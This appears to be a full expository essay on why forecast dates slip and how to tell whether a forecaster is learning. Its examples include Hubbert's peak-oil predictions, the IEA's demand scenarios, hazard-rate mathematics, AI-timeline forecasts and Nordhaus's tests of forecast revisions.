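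With k fixed, the years remaining until the peak depend only on the ratio of U to Q0. If estimates of recoverable oil grow in proportion to the oil already used, the predicted peak stays the same number of years away, and the slip rate is 1. In the first row, cumulative oil use grows by 2.5% a year. A forecaster who also raised U by 2.5% a year, or 45 billion barrels, would announce every year that the peak was happening now.

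### One success and its expiry

Hubbert's reputation rests on his forecast for US oil production. He estimated that the country had 150 billion barrels of recoverable oil, which put the peak in 1965. To allow for error, he also drew a curve for 200 billion barrels, which peaked in 1970. American production did peak in 1970, at 3.5 billion barrels, and then declined for 38 years. The US National Academy of Sciences later called his theory a "mathematical proof".

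Hubbert's preferred date for the peak in U.S. oil production, 1965, passed without a peak. The correct date, 1970, came from his upper limit for the amount of recoverable oil. Still, naming the right year fourteen years ahead, even as the later of two, was a real achievement when many in the industry expected decades of growth.

Then oil companies learned to combine horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks dense rock so that oil can flow. American production fell to a low of 1.8 billion barrels in 2008, passed the 1970 record in 2018 and reached 4.5 billion in 2019. Deming calculates that this was more than 13 times the figure for that year on Hubbert's preferred curve. By the end of 2021 the country had produced a total of 239 billion barrels, 39 billion more than Hubbert's upper limit for what it would ever produce.

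A predicted oil peak takes much longer to check than a predicted flood, because production may fall for a while and then recover. Nobody could tell in 1971 whether US production had peaked in 1970. Hubbert's 1970 date looked right for almost half a century. A long decline did begin then, but the country's output eventually rose above its 1970 level.

### The record of dates for the world

Forecasts of the world peak had no comparable run of success.

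| Year of forecast | Forecaster | What was to peak | Predicted date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Hubbert | World crude oil | About 2000 | Output kept rising |
| 1974 | Hubbert | World oil | 1995, if current trends continued | Output kept rising |
| 1977 | Jimmy Carter, US president | World oil | After "another 6 or 8 years", so 1983–85 | Output dipped in the early 1980s as demand fell, then passed its old level |
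| 1989 | Colin Campbell, as his critic Michael Lynch reads him | World oil | 1989 | Output kept rising |
| 1998 | Campbell and Jean Laherrère | World conventional oil | Before 2010 | Conventional output levelled off from about 2005 |
| 2001 | Kenneth Deffeyes | World oil | Some time in the decade | Crude output stalled after 2005, then rose |
| 2004 | Deffeyes | World oil | Thanksgiving Day, 24 November 2005 | As above |
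| 2006 | Deffeyes | World oil | 16 December 2005 | As above |
| 2007–2009 | Newsletter of ASPO Ireland, a peak-oil group that Campbell founded | All liquid fuels | 2011, then 2010, then 2008 | Output passed its 2008 level within a few years |

Hubbert moved his own predicted date for the world peak earlier. By the 1970s he was using larger estimates of recoverable oil than in 1956, which would have postponed the peak if consumption had followed the path he expected. But people were burning oil much faster than that. His 1956 curve for the world peaked at about 12.5 billion barrels a year, and by 1977 the world was producing 21.7 billion.

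Hubbert also made his 1974 date conditional on current trends continuing, and they did not. The price shocks of 1973 and 1979 made people use less oil, so the supply lasted longer. A defender can fairly say that this condition was not met. An economist might answer that people always use less of something when its price rises, and that a method that leaves out price cannot account for this.

Deffeyes, a Princeton geologist who had worked with Hubbert at Shell, made the most precise of these forecasts. He estimated the world's total oil at about 2,000 billion barrels and worked out the day when half would be used. When the figures for 2005 came in, he moved the peak by three weeks, which suggests more accuracy than the forecast had. Nobody knew the total to within 1%, and with the world producing about 27 billion barrels of crude a year, an error of that size would shift the halfway point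 by more than four months.

The December date had already passed when he published it. The last ASPO date was also in the past when it appeared, in May 2009, when the newsletter moved the peak to 2008. Because both dates had already passed, only a later rise in production could refute them, and for several years it looked as though that wouldn't happen. According to the US Energy Information Administration, the world produced about 74 million barrels of crude a day in 2005 and hardly more in 2010, but about 83 million by 2018.

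### What the critics say

The economists Morris Adelman and Michael Lynch argued in 1997 that the method treats recoverable oil as a fixed quantity when it depends on price, knowledge and technology. Deming agrees. He accepts that the earth's crust contains a fixed amount of petroleum, but says the U in Hubbert's formula is only the recoverable part, which engineers keep increasing. In 1957 the oil economist Richard Gonzalez objected that Hubbert's range of 150 to 200 billion barrels was too low for the United States. He cited a government estimate of 300 billion and thought even that might look conservative in twenty years. Cumulative US production has since passed 200 billion barrels and is still rising towards 300 billion.

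At a United Nations conference in 1949, Hubbert acknowledged that past estimates of oil reserves had usually been too low, "and often grossly so", but he believed that newer surveys of the world's sedimentary rocks had fixed this. In 1956 he also considered better recovery techniques, but he expected them only to slow the decline after the peak, leaving its date unchanged. That assumption caused much of the error in his forecast. If new techniques can add to production at any time, they can postpone a peak or produce a second one.

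To support the bell curve, Hubbert cited Ohio, where oil production had peaked around 1896 and then slowly declined. In the same paper he described Illinois, where production peaked twice. The second peak was about four times as high as the first, because prospectors had begun to use the seismograph in 1937. A bell curve fitted to the first Illinois peak would have given a forecast that was far too low. Hubbert assumed that the country would follow Ohio's pattern, but Ohio's own production later rose again, and in 2019 it exceeded that of the 1890s.

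Deming goes too far when he concludes that the method never had any validity. He relies on passages in which Hubbert conceded that a production curve may have "one or more maxima". But a forecaster can admit that several shapes are possible and still have reason to choose one. Hubbert's choice held up in the United States for 38 years. His concession does mean that the result was not a proof, though his admirers called it one more than he did.

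The shape of the curve is also weaker evidence of depletion than it looks. Deming cites Peter McCabe's work on Pennsylvania anthracite, a hard coal whose production closely followed Hubbert's symmetrical bell curve. Production fell because demand fell, while plenty of anthracite remained in the ground.

Lynch also complains that people who used the method did not ask why earlier dates had failed. They put a larger U into the formula and published the new answer, although a series of estimates that all prove too low is a reason to doubt the method. The complaint fits Deffeyes, who blamed three weeks of error on incomplete data. If Lynch reads Campbell correctly, Campbell had announced a peak in 1989, but the complaint fits him less well because by 1998 he and Laherrère were at least using a large industry database of individual oil fields, so they had changed more than the value of U.

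Deming blames Hubbert's errors on ideology, particularly his youthful enthusiasm for technocracy, a movement that wanted engineers to run the economy. Deming has strong political views of his own and describes alternatives to oil as fruitless. Neither man's politics affects the production figures, but one of Deming's comparisons needs correcting. He says world crude production rose from 21.7 billion barrels in 1977 to 34 billion in 2018. The 2018 figure equals 93 million barrels a day, about ten million more than the Energy Information Administration's count of crude, and appears to include natural gas liquids, the light hydrocarbons such as propane that come up with natural gas. Crude alone rose to about 30 billion barrels, still far more than the forecasts of a peak by 2005 allowed.

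### Narrowing the prediction

That slip matters because the main defence of the peak-oil forecasters depends on which liquids one counts. Conventional oil is crude that flows from an ordinary reservoir into an ordinary well. Total liquids also include natural gas liquids, biofuels, and oil from fractured shale and Canada's tar sands. In 2019 Ugo Bardi, an Italian chemist who has long written about depletion, argued that Campbell and Laherrère's 1998 forecast had been roughly right about conventional oil but had underestimated the rest.

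The figures partly support him. In its 2010 outlook, the International Energy Agency estimated that conventional crude production had peaked in 2006 at about 70 million barrels a day, and did not expect it to reach that level again. Most of the later growth in oil production came from American shale and other unconventional sources.

But this kind of defence can be abused. A forecaster whose date has passed can keep the date and narrow what he predicted. If oil production rises after the predicted peak, he can say that he meant only conventional oil, and if that rises too, he can exclude deepwater oil as well. Harold Camping did something similar when he said that the judgment day he had predicted for May 2011 had come invisibly. A reader can tell whether a distinction is honest or an excuse by checking whether the forecaster drew it before the date passed, which varies from one forecast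 to the next.

Campbell and Laherrère's 1998 article explicitly predicted a peak in conventional oil and dealt separately with tar sands and heavy oil. By the IEA's figures, their date of "before 2010" held up well.

The same defence doesn't work for the ASPO newsletter. Its dates of 2011, 2010 and 2008 were for all liquids, so they already included everything that Bardi's distinction would exclude. Campbell's tables in those years also had a narrower category, "regular conventional" oil, which left out deepwater and polar oil, and the newsletter published both forecasts. A reader who remembers only the narrower forecast will think the newsletter's record was better than it was.

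Deffeyes announced a day in 2005 as the peak of world oil production. Adding the word "conventional" to his claim now makes the date look nearly right, but that change relies on hindsight.

Some of Hubbert's defenders would also like to leave fractured shale out when judging his American forecast, but this distinction came too late. Hubbert meant his 200 billion barrels as a generous limit on all the crude oil the country would ever produce, and he considered improved techniques when he set it. Shale oil is crude oil that companies reached with an improved technique. Nobody needed to exclude it to defend his 1970 date until 2018, when American production passed its 1970 level.

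Limiting a forecast to conventional oil can make it less useful, even when the forecaster sets that limit in advance. People worried about peak oil because they expected shortages, and a driver doesn't care whether petrol comes from a conventional well. Campbell and Laherrère called their article "The End of Cheap Oil", and the price did climb from under $20 a barrel in 1998 to more than $140 in 2008. High prices then helped to pay for the shale wells that ended the scare. Deming notes that in April 2020, when the pandemic had cut demand, the price of an oil contract briefly fell to about $30 below zero.

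### A different peak

By the 2020s, most forecasts of a peak in oil concerned demand. In these forecasts, production falls because drivers switch to electric cars, and the oil left in the ground goes unsold, as the anthracite did. Hubbert had predicted a peak caused by scarcity, but both events are called "peak oil", so they are easily confused. When the IEA published a scenario without a peak in November 2025, OPEC hoped that the world had moved past the mistaken idea of "peak oil", as Reporter.gr's *IEA* relates. OPEC was talking about demand, yet the same article explains the phrase as a peak in production. Someone who says that peak oil has slipped from 2005 to 2030 is mistaking an agency's scenario about electric cars for a revision of a geologist's forecast of scarcity.

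Readers can compare the IEA's own dates with each other if they keep its scenarios separate. Evans (2026) explains the two relevant ones in *IEA*, an article for the climate publication Carbon Brief. The *stated policies* scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force. The *current policies* scenario includes only those already in law or in force. The agency revived the current policies scenario in 2025, about five years after dropping it. The table gives world oil demand in millions of barrels a day.

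| IEA outlook | Scenario | Peak in oil demand | Demand in 2035 | Demand in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Stated policies | Before 2030 | | |
| 2024 | Stated policies | Around 2030 | About 99 | 93 |
| 2025 | Stated policies | Around 2030 | 100 | 97 |
| 2025 | Current policies | None by 2050 | 105 | 113 |
| 2026 | Stated policies | Around 2030 | Just over 101 | |

The stated-policies figures for 2025 come from Argus Media, a company that reports energy prices, which judged the path to 2035 broadly the same as a year earlier. S&P Global's *IEA sees global oil demand rising until 2050 under current policies* (2025) gives the current-policies figures. It also gives the size of the revision for 2035, from which the 2024 figure follows. For 2026, The Times of Israel's *Iran war sparked ‘largest threat’ to energy security in history* gives the date of the peak, and Khaleej Times' *Energy-security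 response to Iran war could cut oil demand by 4%* (2026) gives the level in 2035.

Within the stated-policies scenario, the date moved from "before 2030" to "around 2030", a shift of perhaps a year or two at most, and then stayed there. But if a reader compares the 2024 scenario with the revived one of 2025, the peak seems to jump from 2030 to some time after 2050. This apparent slip rate of at least 20 comes entirely from comparing two sets of assumptions.

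Someone who read only Fortune could mistakenly conclude that the IEA had abandoned its date for peak oil and then gone back to it. In *IEA heralds ‘the Age of Electricity’*, Lichtenberg (2025) reported that oil would peak around 2030 in the stated-policies scenario, but the headline was that it might not peak then "after all". A year later, Blum (2026) wrote in *As attention spans move on from Iran and oil* that demand would peak by 2030. OPEC claimed that the 2025 outlook had proved it right, but current policies was only one of the outlook's scenarios, as Axios noted in *Influential study sees momentum ebbing on cutting global CO2 emissions* (2025).

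For five years the IEA had offered stated policies as its guide to where the world was heading, and many readers took 2030 as its best guess for the peak. By bringing back a second scenario with no peak and putting it beside the first, the agency suggested that it had become less sure governments would do what they had announced. Reporter.gr attributes the scenario's return to pressure from the Trump administration, whose energy secretary had called the forecast of a peak nonsense. Gregory Brew, an analyst quoted in the same article, doubted that politics explained the change and pointed to slow sales of electric cars in the United States. The IEA said the scenario was worth revisiting now that the pandemic and the energy crisis of 2022 were over.

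The agency also insists that its scenarios are not forecasts, which protects it much as "if current trends continue" protected Hubbert. If oil demand is still growing in 2033, the IEA can say that governments didn't carry out their stated policies, and it may well be right. Critics still attack the date from both sides. *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts*, from NCEA, a think tank that has repeatedly criticised the agency's outlooks, considers a plateau around 2030 unlikely. The climate think tank Ember told Axios that the same scenario underestimates clean technology.

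The slope after the peak did change from year to year. The stated-policies figure for 2035 rose by about 1.3 million barrels a day in 2025 and by about another million in 2026. It is now within 1% of actual demand in 2025, which Mint's *India to drive global oil demand growth* gives as 102 million. On a curve that flat, a small increase in every year's demand after 2030 could move the peak by several years while hardly changing how much oil the world burns.

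### The war of 2026

In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which then blockaded the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's oil shipments. Oil demand fell that year for the first time since the pandemic. In Inside Climate News' *Global Oil Demand Falls for the First Time Since COVID*, Samantha Gross of the Brookings Institution said the shock would probably hasten the long-term decline. The IEA added a scenario in which governments respond by speeding up electrification and efficiency, and demand falls to 97 million barrels a day in 2035 and 85 million in 2050. According to Argus Media's *Opec revises 2050 oil demand forecast higher* (2026), OPEC instead raised its long-term forecast in June, arguing that governments now cared more about secure and affordable supplies of oil and gas.

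Oil demand may have peaked earlier than forecast. In its monthly report for November, summarised in WAM's *World oil demand forecast to fall by 2.7 mb/d in 2026* (2026), the IEA forecast that demand would fall by 2.7 million barrels a day in 2026, to 102.3 million, and recover by 2 million in 2027. That would leave it about 0.7 million below its 2025 level. If demand never makes up the difference, 2025 will have been the peak, about five years before the date in the stated-policies scenario.

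Even this comparison can mislead, because the monthly figures and the annual outlook evidently don't count the same things. The monthly figures imply that the world used 105 million barrels a day in 2025, but the outlook's figure for the same year is 102 million. Anyone who compared the monthly total for 2025 with the peak of 102 million in that year's outlook would conclude that demand had already exceeded that peak by three million barrels a day.

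## When should a rational forecaster move the date later?

Hubbert's followers moved their dates because one of their numbers was wrong. A forecaster who has every number right must still move a predicted date later if time passes without the event. How far it should move depends on how she spread the probability over the years. With no other new evidence, one sound forecast moves half a year later for every calendar year that passes, and another moves almost seven years later.

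### What a forecaster can foresee about her own revisions

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event is certain to happen within the next twenty years and is equally likely at any moment in that period. The mean and median of her forecast are both year 10. The event has a 5% chance of happening in the first year. If it doesn't, her date moves to year 10.5, the midpoint of the remaining nineteen years. She can therefore be 95% sure today that a year from now she will have postponed her date by six months.

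She should not say 10.5 now, because there is a 5% chance that the event comes 9.5 years before her date. The likely small delay and the unlikely large advance balance exactly, because 95% of 0.5 and 5% of 9.5 are both 0.475. A forecast is a *martingale* if its average over everything the forecaster might learn next equals its value today. This rule, also called *conservation of expected evidence*, follows from the laws of probability, and it means that she should not expect her forecast to change on average.

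A forecaster can follow the rule and still predict the direction of a revision, though people often take the rule to forbid this. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith shows this in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) with the example of a man who is 99% sure that Trump has won an election and is about to open a newspaper that will settle it. The man can be 99% sure that his confidence is about to rise, but he can't raise it in advance because there is a 1% chance that it will drop to zero.

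The rule holds exactly for the average date, if one exists, and for the chance that the event happens by a given deadline. It holds only roughly for the median. Real forecasters often break it. *Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) found that revisions to economic and energy forecasts tended to continue in the same direction as earlier ones. The philosopher Kevin Dorst disputes the rule itself. According to *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a reply arguing against him, he holds that rational beliefs can drift predictably when evidence is hard to interpret. That might apply to evidence about technical progress, but it matters less for the passage of time, since people can usually agree that a year has gone by without the event.

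### Three forecasts and ten quiet years

Three forecasters each start with a median forecast of year 10, and then ten years pass without the event or any other news. They differ in their *hazard rate*, the chance that the event happens in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet. The table gives this rate per year.

| Forecast | Hazard rate at the start | Hazard rate at year 10 | Median after ten quiet years | Slip rate |
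|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over years 0 to 20 | 5% | 10% | Year 15 | 0.5 |
| Constant hazard | 6.9% | 6.9% | Year 20 | 1 |
| Heavy-tailed | 10% | 5% | Year 30 | 2 |

If the event has not happened by year 10, the uniform forecaster has ten possible years left, so the new median is year 15. The constant-hazard forecaster's median is still ten years ahead, so it moves to year 20. The heavy-tailed forecaster initially put the chance that the event would not have happened by year *t* at 1/(1 + *t*/10). That chance is a half at year 10 and a quarter at year 30, so the new median is year 30.

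The slip rates follow from the hazard rates:

slip rate from waiting alone = hazard rate today ÷ hazard rate at the median date

To see why, write S(*t*) for the chance that the event has not happened by time *t*. The median *m* is the date at which S(*m*) is half of S(*t*), and differentiating both sides with respect to *t* gives the formula. Each year without the event uses up probability at today's rate, and the median has to move far enough to replace it at the rate that applies at the median date. If a rational forecaster's date moves back by more than a year for each year that passes, and her only news is that the event hasn't happened, she thinks the event is more likely now than it will be at the predicted date if it still hasn't happened by then.

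The uniform forecast suits an event with a last possible date. *Statistical Features of Earthquake Temporal Occurrence* gives the example of waiting for a subway train, where each minute of waiting makes the next train seem closer. If year 20 also passes, the forecaster cannot update her forecast, because it gave no chance to any later year. She would need a new forecast to name a new date. Leland Jensen was in that position once the minute he had named for the start of nuclear war had passed.

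A constant hazard suits an event that happens by chance, without accumulated progress, like the decay of a radioactive atom. Waiting brings the event no closer, and the forecaster learns nothing from the wait. The joke that fusion is always thirty years away amounts to a constant hazard of about 2.3% a year. This forecast is coherent but odd for an engineering project, since it implies that decades of research have brought the reactor no nearer.

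The heavy-tailed forecast suits someone who doesn't know how hard the goal is to reach and takes each year that passes without success as a sign that it is harder than she thought.

### When waiting is evidence

Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is equally likely to be easy, with a 20% chance of happening each year, or hard, with a 2% chance. Her estimate for the first year is 11%. The chance of ten years passing without the event is 11% if it is easy and 82% if it is hard. If those ten years do pass without it, she should be 88% sure that the event is hard, and her estimate for the next year should fall to about 4%, even though the event itself has not become any harder.

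Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, work this out for someone who knows almost nothing about the rate. If the event has a fixed yearly rate λ, the chance that it stays away for *t* more years is e^(−λ*t*). They average this over the possible values of λ. For an event that has not happened in *T* years of watching, the chance of *t* more years without it comes to

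1/(1 + *t*/*T*)

which equals a half when *t* equals *T*. So the median further wait is as long as the wait so far. The heavy-tailed forecaster in the table is in the position of someone who had already watched for ten years when she made her first forecast.

This is the pattern that Turchi remembered from fusion research, where the remaining wait for a reactor always seemed to equal the age of the programmes. Anyone who knew only how long the programmes had run without success would have given the same dates, even though his account sounds like a string of broken promises. The plasma physicists knew far more than that, so the match doesn't show that their forecasts were rational, but it does show that a slip rate of 2 isn't enough to prove a forecaster irrational.

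The rule works badly for forecasters who know more than how long the wait has lasted. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott used a closely related rule to predict how long things would last from their age alone, and *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* criticises him for ignoring known time scales. A forecast of when a new play will close, for example, should take into account that it has to get through its first reviews, and that later its backers may run out of patience or its star may tire of the part. Sevilla and Erdil also concede that their rule gives poor guidance when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is still short. If a government had started a reactor programme five years ago, the rule would give it a 50% chance of success within the next five, even if construction alone would take ten.

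Earthquake researchers have faced the same question. Sornette and Knopoff, in *The Paradox of the expected Time until the Next Earthquake*, showed that a long quiet spell on a fault can shorten or lengthen the expected remaining wait, depending on how common very long intervals between earthquakes are. The wait shortens if the probability of such intervals falls off faster than in the constant-hazard case, and lengthens if it falls off more slowly. Many people expect it to shorten because stress keeps building up.

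They also showed that a constant hazard is enough to push the date back faster than the calendar if the forecaster has to estimate the rate. Their estimate of the average interval is

(current quiet spell + sum of past intervals) ÷ *n*

where *n* counts the past intervals plus the current one. With nine past intervals, each further quiet year adds a tenth of a year to the estimated average, so the predicted date moves 1.1 years later. With none, the average equals the quiet spell itself and the slip rate is 2, as in Sevilla and Erdil's rule. (Both methods in effect count one success that has not occurred.) Forecasts of a first fusion plant or the end of the world are in this position, because no earlier cases fix the rate.

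Data can't show which shape is right. Sornette and Knopoff point out that nobody can know how often intervals longer than any yet observed will occur, and that setting a maximum length for the intervals reverses the answer. A forecaster has to defend her choice of shape by explaining what would cause the event.

### Events that have left the sample

If a hundred unrelated events are each forecast as equally likely to happen at any time in the next 20 years, the average predicted date is year 10. If the forecasts are sound, about fifty of the events will have happened by year 10, at an average date of year 5, and the forecasts for the other fifty will have moved to year 15. The average over all hundred is still year 10, so the forecasts as a group have not drifted. But nobody still forecasts the events that have already happened, so anyone who looks only at the forecasts being made in year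 10 will find that every one has been postponed.

The remark "they have been saying that for thirty years" can only apply to events that have not happened in thirty years. Fusion is still pending, and people still make the joke about it. Electric rocket propulsion left the sample of pending predictions when spacecraft began to use it.

This is survivorship bias again, but here the successes drop out of sight, rather than the failures as with Kelly's religious groups, so forecasters look worse than they are. The bias is stronger when the events differ in difficulty, because the easy ones tend to happen early and the pending ones are mostly hard. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026), a paper on mortality, treats the falling death rate in the young as the same kind of selection. If each person carries clocks that ring at constant but different rates,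 the fast clocks ring first, and those that have not yet rung are mostly slow.

Selection also affects how to apply Nordhaus's finding. Even a perfect forecaster will tend to keep moving the date later until the event happens, so a fair test has to include events that have happened.

### News that brings the date forward

Waiting pushes a date later, but other evidence can pull it earlier at the same time. After two quiet years, waiting alone would move the constant-hazard forecaster's median from year 10 to year 12. But if experiments in those two years went much better than she expected and she doubles her hazard rate, the remaining wait halves from ten years to five, and her new median is year 7. Readers see the date move three years earlier, which is the net effect of a two-year delay from waiting and a five-year advance from the experiments.

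To keep her date at year 10, she would have had to raise her hazard rate by a quarter. So a forecaster whose date stays put must have had good news. In the survey by Takeda and colleagues, the expected date for a demonstration fusion plant stayed at about 2040 from 2012 to 2022. If the same people made all the forecasts, they must have become more hopeful over the decade.

The same split helps explain large revisions. If the constant-hazard forecaster moves her date five years later within two years, waiting accounts for two of those five years, and disappointing news must account for the other three. It is fair to ask her what that news was.

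A forecaster should change her date only in response to results she did not expect. If she had already assumed the experiments would succeed, their success should not bring her date forward, but a failure should push it back. Carlsmith makes the same point about people who say they expect AI to improve quickly and then become much more worried each time it does.

### When the best chance comes soon

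Some forecasters think the event has a good chance of happening in the next few years and a much smaller one afterwards. Patel (2025) argued this about AGI in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*. He wrote that the computing power used to train leading AI systems had been growing more than fourfold a year, and that limits on chips, electricity and money would prevent this from continuing beyond the decade. After 2030, progress would have to come mostly from better algorithms, where the easy gains would run out too. He concluded that "the yearly probability of AGI craters".

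Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 13% chance in each of the next five years and 2% in every year after that, provided it has not already happened. This is how her median moves if it stays away:

| Years passed without the event | Median date |
|---|---|
| 0 | Year 5 |
| 1 | Year 12 |
| 2 | Year 19 |
| 3 | Year 26 |
| 4 | Year 32 |
| 5 | Year 39 |

Her date has moved 34 years later in five years, although she has not changed her mind about anything. At the start, the five good years held just over half of her probability, so the median fell at the end of them. Each year that passes without the event removes a 13% chance, and it takes almost seven later years with a 2% chance each to replace it, so the median moves almost seven years later.

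After three quiet years, her mode (the single most likely year) is still the next year, although her median is more than twenty years away.

A large jump can therefore be a sign of consistency if the forecaster said beforehand that the chance would fall and why. Anyone can check Patel's reason in 2031 by seeing whether computing power is still growing as fast as before. If it is, he would have reason to keep his hazard rate up, and the date should not jump so far. But a forecaster who reaches the end of the five good years and then says the next five are the crucial ones has made a new forecast, which waiting alone does not justify.

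In the example of easy and hard events, the hazard fell because the forecaster was learning about a rate that stayed the same. Patel instead expects the rate itself to fall. Both can produce the same sequence of dates, so a reader has to look at the forecaster's reasons to tell them apart.

If the event may never happen, a forecaster can end up with no median date. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, studied people looking for something that might not be there. As the search continues without success, the chance of success on the next try rises while the chance of ever succeeding falls. The same can happen as a forecaster waits for an event. Suppose she gives it an 8% chance in each of the next ten years and a 20% chance of never happening. Her median is early in year 7.

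| Years passed without the event | Chance in the next year | Chance that it ever happens | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 80% | Year 6.25 |
| 5 | 13% | 67% | Year 8.75 |
| 8 | 22% | 44% | None |

After eight years without the event, the forecaster should say that it will probably never happen, but also that it is nearly three times as likely to happen in the coming year as it was in the first.

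### What to do about a revision one can foresee

A forecaster who expects to postpone her date if nothing happens has no reason to postpone it today, because her present date already allows for that case. But she can publish the later date in advance. The uniform forecaster could say "year 10, or year 15 if it hasn't happened by then". If year 10 passes without the event, readers can compare her new date with year 15, and any difference must come from something other than the passage of time.

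A forecaster who expects her estimate to rise or fall on average should change it now. Carlsmith imagines someone who is 80% sure that a future AI model will be "scary smart". If it is, he will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if not, at 10%. His estimate today should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. If he says 10% because the danger does not yet feel real, his estimates are inconsistent, and he should correct today's without waiting for the model.

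Carlsmith had made a similar mistake. In 2021 he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant AI systems would exist by then at 65%. Together these implied that if such systems arrived, he would put the chance of catastrophe at only about 8%. He soon realised that he would be much more frightened than that if he saw one, and more than doubled his estimate.

He adds that nobody should think there is more than a 1-in-*x* chance that their probability for an event will later grow *x*-fold. If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening by 2035, she can have at most a one-in-five chance of ever raising that to 50%. If the chance were greater, her average future estimate would exceed 10% even if it fell to zero in every other case.

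A rational forecaster can still be almost certain that an estimate will rise slightly. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, a boat is heading down a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will say so. One waterfall in ten would be big enough to kill the people on board, so their chance of dying is 8%. There is an 80% chance that they will pass the first mile without seeing a sign, and then their risk will rise to 10%. Someone who thinks AGI is likely but a catastrophe from it is unlikely may similarly expect to become somewhat more worried as AGI approaches. But someone whose estimate jumps from 8% to 50% when no sign appears has either learned something else or had the wrong figure before.

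A forecaster who expects to change his mind shouldn't always do so early. Someone afraid of flying knows he will think a crash more likely once he is on the plane, but he shouldn't raise his estimate in the departure lounge. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self more than his present one on AI, because his future self will have seen more, but he calls this a judgment.

He also warns against using the rule to defend an old number. By his own limit, he should have thought it less than 50% likely in 2021 that his estimate would double. He isn't sure whether new evidence justified the change or the first figure was wrong, and he thinks it best in such cases to say "oops" and move on. The same goes for dates. A forecaster who realises that her date is ten years too early should move it by ten years at once. If she moves it by one year in each of the next ten, she will spend most of that time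 giving readers a date she knows is wrong.

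## Which patterns of revision show that a source is not learning?

The clearest sign that a source is not learning is a run of missed dates, each of which the source had called very likely. Three such misses can be enough. Economists have subtler tests of how a source's revisions relate to each other, but these need far more revisions than most public forecasters make. The number of postponements is weak evidence, because an honest forecaster also moves the date later as time passes without the event.

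### Missed windows

Suppose a source gives an event an 80% chance of happening within five years. When it doesn't happen, the source gives the same odds for a new five-year window, and later for a third, but the event happens in none of them. If the source is *calibrated*, meaning that its 80% claims come true about 80% of the time, it had a 0.2 chance of missing each window and a 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 chance of missing all three. If its dates carry little information and the true chance was 10% each time, the chance of three misses was 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. Three misses are therefore about 91 times as likely from the uninformative source as from the calibrated one.

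That ratio multiplies the reader's starting odds. A reader who started with odds of ten to one that the source was calibrated should now put the odds at about nine to one that it isn't.

The result depends heavily on how confident the source was:

| Stated chance for each window | Chance that a calibrated source misses all three | Ratio if the true chance was 10% each time | Ratio if the true chance was zero |
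|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.008 | 91 | 125 |
| 50% | 0.125 | 5.8 | 8 |
| 25% | 0.422 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

The last column shows the strongest case a critic could make from three misses. For a source that gave each window a 25% chance, it is only 2.4 to 1, and it would take about 25 missed windows to match three misses at 80%. The middle row covers a source that gives its median each time. Three successive median dates from a calibrated source will pass without the event one time in eight, so a reader who follows a few dozen good forecasters should expect several to have that record.

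The ratio also depends on whether the source lowered its confidence after each failure. If it had said 80%, then 50%, then 30%, a calibrated source would have missed all three with probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.07, and the ratio would be about 10 instead of 91. Most of the evidence against the source therefore comes from its repeating 80% after being wrong.

Multiplying the chances of missing each window is valid only if the source stated each window after the last one had failed. Suppose a forecaster says on a single day that an event has a 50% chance of happening by 2030, 70% by 2035 and 80% by 2040, and all three years pass without it. The chance of missing all three deadlines was 20%, because an event that misses 2040 has also missed the earlier two. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.3 by 0.2 gives 3%, which is wrong because her later figures already included the chance that the event would come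 by 2030. A window announced after 2030 has passed would be a new claim that takes the failure into account. Overlapping windows cause the same problem, because the same uneventful years can make several of them fail. Windows from different people can't be treated as independent either, so ten forecasters who all miss the same deadline don't count as ten separate failures.

Many sources also escape the test by never giving a probability. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), a paper on making experts' predictions easier to check, notes that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90% depending on the context. It proposes numerical forecasts with a public score as the remedy. Among the prophets in Montana, Leland Jensen claimed certainty, and a source that does so fails the test at its first miss. Neal Chase hedged his dates without giving probabilities that readers could multiply together.

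### Revisions that predict the next revision

A source can be slow to learn without missing any window if it keeps changing its predicted date before that date arrives. Nordhaus devised a test for this. If a forecast already contains everything the forecaster knows, only news can change it, and news by definition can't be predicted from past revisions. Successive revisions of a forecast for one event should therefore be uncorrelated.

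Suppose a setback moves the right date for an event from 2030 to 2038. A prompt forecaster changes her date by eight years at once, and her next revision could be earlier or later. A reluctant forecaster moves half the remaining distance each year, to 2034, then 2036, then 2037. Her revisions of four, two and one years are all postponements, and anyone who notices the pattern can work out that she is heading for 2038.

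Nordhaus followed successive forecasts of the same event, whereas most studies at the time compared forecasts of different events. This let him see that revisions tended to continue in the same direction, which they did in 50 of his 51 tests, covering oil prices, the economy and energy use. In an earlier study of about 1,200 revisions made between 1978 and 1982, Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) concluded that forecasters absorb news slowly and behave as if they disliked large, rapid changes, perhaps because these look inconsistent. Estimates of recoverable oil, which rose repeatedly, fit the same pattern.

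While an event is still pending, waiting alone moves every honest forecaster's predicted date later each year, so that shift should be subtracted before the test is applied. If a forecaster assumes a constant hazard rate, her median should move one year later for each year that passes without the event. If it moves three years later instead, two of those years are unexplained. Bad news could account for that once, but if the same two extra years appear in five revisions in a row, she should have anticipated them.

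The test also assumes that the date is the forecaster's real expectation. NASA's own analysts had thought it unlikely that the Webb telescope would meet one of its launch targets. When NASA postponed that target, the delay was predictable, but it did not show that the analysts were failing to learn.

A source that fails the test for uncorrelated revisions is learning too slowly, which is a milder fault than not learning at all. Passing is only weak evidence that a source is learning. Someone who knew nothing could toss a coin each January, move her date two years later for heads and two years earlier for tails, and still pass, because her revisions would be uncorrelated.

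### How far a probability should move

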